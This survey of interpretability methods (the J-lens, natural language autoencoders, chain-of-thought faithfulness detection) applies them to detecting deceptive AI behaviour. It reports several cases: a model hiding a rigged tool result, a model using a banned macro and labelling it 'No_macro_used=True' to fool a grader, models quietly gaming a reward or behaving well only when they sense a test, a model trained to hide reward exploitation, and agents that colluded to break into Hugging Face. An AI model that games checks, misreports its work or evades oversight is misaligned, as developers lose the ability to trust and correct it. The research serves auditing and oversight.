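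The steering results are good evidence that these patterns can change what the model does. They don't show how much of the original 22% was due to the "desperate" vector, because steering pushes activations away from their normal values. The vectors track whichever emotion matters to the text at that moment, which may belong to a character in a story. For example, the "desperate" vector was active when the model read the executive begging a colleague to keep quiet. Anthropic doesn't claim that the model feels anything. The study doesn't trace how the model computes these vectors or what later layers do with them.

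### Reading words from the middle of a forward pass

The emotion study needed a list of words to look for, but the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, checks every token in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed this method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token, it estimates how strongly the activations at some middle layer would, on average, push the model towards writing that token now or later.

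The calculation starts with a small change to the residual stream at that layer. A computer works out how the change would affect the stream at the last layer, then averages this effect over 1,000 prompts and all later positions in the text. The result is a table of numbers, J, which stands in for all the layers that the lens skips:

scores = U · (J · x)

Here x is the residual stream at the chosen layer, and U is the model's last set of weights, which turns the final stream into a score for each token. (The full version also rescales the stream before multiplying by U.)

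For example, suppose raising one number in the stream by 0.1 raises the score of "orange" by 0.05, 0.01 and 0.03 on three prompts. Per unit, the effects are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, so the average is 0.3. If the number in the stream is 4 on a new prompt, it adds 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to the lens's score for "orange". Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps the general tendency.

An older method, the logit lens, multiplies x by U and leaves out J. It works well near the end of the network, but earlier layers store information in a different form, so its results there are mostly unreadable. The J-lens works in earlier layers than the logit lens does, though its results are noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

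Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied Sonnet 4.5. In one experiment, they told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the word with the highest lens score at many layers was "orange", which appeared in neither the instruction nor the sentence. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens gave "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

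They also tested whether these directions affect what the model reports. When they asked it to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. Swapping the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" one changed the answer to "Rugby". The table gives the results for 14 categories. "Success" means that the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers.

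| What the researchers swapped | Success |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The part of each item's pattern that a few J-lens directions can reproduce | 59% |
| The rest of each item's pattern | 5% |

The middle row is surprising because that part typically made up only 6–7% of the variation in the pattern. But some of the gap follows from the method. The lens picks out directions that push the model towards writing a word, so they should affect which word it writes. In a better test, researchers injected the "lightning" direction while the model was reading a message about implanted thoughts. The model used the word later, when it had to name the thought it had detected, rather than writing it everywhere.

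Gurnee and colleagues compare these word-like patterns to the global workspace in a theory of how the brain works. According to the theory, many specialised processes run without our awareness, and information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to all of them at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people can describe, control and reason with the small part of their brain activity that is conscious. When the researchers suppressed the word-like patterns in the model, it still wrote fluently but struggled with complicated reasoning.

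The comparison covers what the patterns do but only part of how they are arranged. In the theory, brain signals travel in loops, whereas a forward pass runs through the layers once. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, two of whom helped develop the theory. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, explain that the report was still changing while they discussed it with one of the researchers, partly because of their questions, so they are well informed but not entirely independent. *J-Space*, a guide that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

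For tracing, the gaps in the lens matter more. The lens has one direction per token, so in its basic form it misses ideas that take several tokens to express. The patterns it can describe never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to continue a passage that needed an adjective next, it chose one, but "adjective" appeared among the top lens words only when they asked which part of speech would come next. An auditor therefore can't rule out deception just because "deceive" doesn't appear in the lens.

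### Translating activations into sentences

Single words leave readers to guess much of what the activations represent. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to write paragraphs about activations. Their system contains two altered copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives the activations at one token and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a more accurate reconstruction.

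The researchers measure accuracy by comparing the reconstruction with the crudest possible guess, which is the average activation:

share explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.15, the share explained is 0.7. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first taught them to match activations with summaries of the preceding text. This gave a share of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the share to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

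The two copies could develop a private code, which would allow a good reconstruction from a false description. If the exact wording carried hidden information, paraphrasing the description or translating it into French should ruin the reconstruction, but both changes made it only slightly worse.

The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about specific details. A statement was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Training improved the reconstructions but didn't noticeably reduce the rate of false statements.

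Those checks work only for statements about the input, because there is no text to compare with a statement about the model's computation. The researchers therefore tested some descriptions by intervention. For the couplet about a carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and pushed the model's activations along the difference. Claude Opus 4.6 then ended the line with the new rhyme about half the time, which is some evidence that the description captured a plan but leaves plenty of room for error.

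### Three cases that behaviour left open

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the message mentioned vodka, but this did not seem to be the trigger. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is the most convincing of the three cases because the training data independently confirmed the explanation.

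The second case came from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Opus 4.6. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. It reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned 492. The reply alone didn't show whether the model had planned to misreport the tool's result.

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer. An attribution graph supported this account, because features for numbers ending in 91 outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. The researchers concluded that the activations reflected the mismatch but showed no sign of a plan to deceive. The reply was still misleading, since the model's instructions were to report results accurately, but a developer would fix this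 problem differently from a plan to deceive users.

In the third case, the internal evidence made the behaviour look worse. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was given a task and told not to use macros, short commands that stand for longer pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The line could have been a careless label. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, citing the model's system card (a developer's public account of how it tested a model), report that the descriptions mentioned a grader and described the line as a trick to mislead it. The model's visible output did not mention a grader.

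That reading depends on the hardest kind of statement to check. The researchers tested a simpler case in Opus 4.6, which normally gives an odd number when asked for one. When the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even numbers, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and steered the model with the difference, which made it give odd numbers more often. Pushing the activations randomly had less effect. This supports the method but doesn't confirm what happened in Mythos Preview.

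### Whether a model recognises a test

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because the situation looks like a test. Gurnee and colleagues found lens words such as "fake" and "fictional" during some tests. When they removed the patterns behind these words, the model sometimes behaved harmfully where it had not before. A developer who saw only the original replies would have judged the model too favourably.

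To measure how common this recognition was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation as "aware" if even one description mentioned a test. More than 5% of conversations met that standard in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never said that it was being tested. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests.

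The percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers read, so they mean little on their own. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, researchers who read 50 descriptions per conversation would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations. Comparisons between percentages are more reliable. Across eleven evaluations, rewriting the prompts to sound more realistic never raised the measured rate and often lowered it.

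In another experiment, AI agents investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its replies, and to hide this. Agents that could read the verbaliser's descriptions of the model's activations found the cause even without seeing the training data. Agents with a sparse autoencoder did no better than those without one. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights already contained some knowledge of the supposed flaws. This makes the result weaker evidence that the verbaliser was reading the activations, though an auditor might not mind where the answer came from.

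### What a chain of thought can show

A chain of thought is much easier to read than activations. It also partly influences the answer, because each token the model writes becomes input to later forward passes. If a model writes "17 × 6 = 102", it can use the 102 later without multiplying again. Developers can also search the text for a stated plan to cheat or a misunderstanding of the instructions.

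But the text a model writes doesn't have to describe the computation that produced it. The model chooses each word by a forward pass whose intermediate steps don't appear in the text. So it can explain a sum by the textbook method after doing it another way, as Haiku did with 36 + 59. It can also reach an answer early and then write a plausible argument for it.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by deleting steps, inserting mistakes, or making the model answer before it has finished writing. If the answer stays the same after they remove half the steps, the model may not have needed those steps, or it may have worked them out internally. The test therefore can't show whether the original text accurately described how the model reached its answer.

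Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, compared the text with attribution graphs instead. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is far smaller than a frontier model. Their method works as follows:

1. In each sentence, pick a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
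2. Build an attribution graph for the sentence using only those tokens.
3. Have a small network condense each graph into a list of numbers, and make a matching list from the model's average activations over the sentence.
4. Link the sentences in each version according to their order and similarity, and measure how far the two patterns of links and numbers differ.
5. Flag the chain of thought as unfaithful if the difference is above a threshold.

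The method was right for 69% of chains of thought about logic problems, 78% about factual questions, and 77–78% about mathematics and biology. A language model that judged only the text scored 53% on logic and 61% on factual questions. On F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, the method's advantage on logic was only two points, at 61 to 59 out of 100.

The labels are also an uncertain standard, because people assigned them by looking for visible signs in each chain of thought, such as reasoning that seemed to justify an answer already chosen. Nobody knows how often these judgements about the text match the model's computation, so a detector could score 100% by learning what looks suspicious to people. The detector also transferred poorly between mathematics and the other subjects.

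Tracing can also require too much memory. A rival method that traced every token ran out of memory on two of the four sets of problems. Shen and colleagues traced only selected tokens, which cut the number traced by 62–69% and roughly halved the memory needed, but frontier models are larger and may write much longer chains of thought.

A related property, monitorability, is how well someone who reads a model's chain of thought can detect what the model is doing. A chain of thought could omit most of the model's computation and still reveal a plan to cheat. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, so developers can't assume that a check that worked on one model will work as well on its successor.

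### Reconstructing events from records

The record of an agent's work includes commands, files and messages as well as reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructed the events largely from what the agents had written and done, and reported in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

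Records like these are strong evidence of which agents communicated and what they did, but weaker evidence of their motives. METR judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. An agent's stated reasons can support that conclusion, but they have the same weakness as any other chain of thought.

Attribution graphs couldn't have replaced the records, because reading one for every token is impractical even for a single long reply. Internal evidence would be more useful for examining a few decisive moments, such as when an agent first chose to join, if someone had saved the activations or could reproduce the run.

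### Which kind of evidence suits which goal

| Goal | Internals | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Record a computation | Every intermediate value, if the developer saves them | Only the text and actions, with none of the steps in between |
| Explain one output | Some of the concepts present and, after an intervention, whether they mattered | The reasons the model wrote, which may not be the ones that mattered |
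| Explain one behaviour over many inputs | Whether a pattern goes with the behaviour and can change its rate | When the behaviour occurs, and which changes to the prompt affect it |
| Explain the whole network | Only fragments so far | Not possible, because different computations can give the same outputs |

Researchers usually need to study both internals and outputs. They first noticed the ignored tool result through behavioural testing, and only then knew which activations to examine. Running a probe or an emotion vector on thousands of conversations takes little compute once someone has chosen what it should detect.

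A model's output can reveal suspicions that internal evidence misses. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test more often than the verbaliser's descriptions mentioned one, partly because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 tokens from replies of several thousand. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it, and the researchers don't yet know why.
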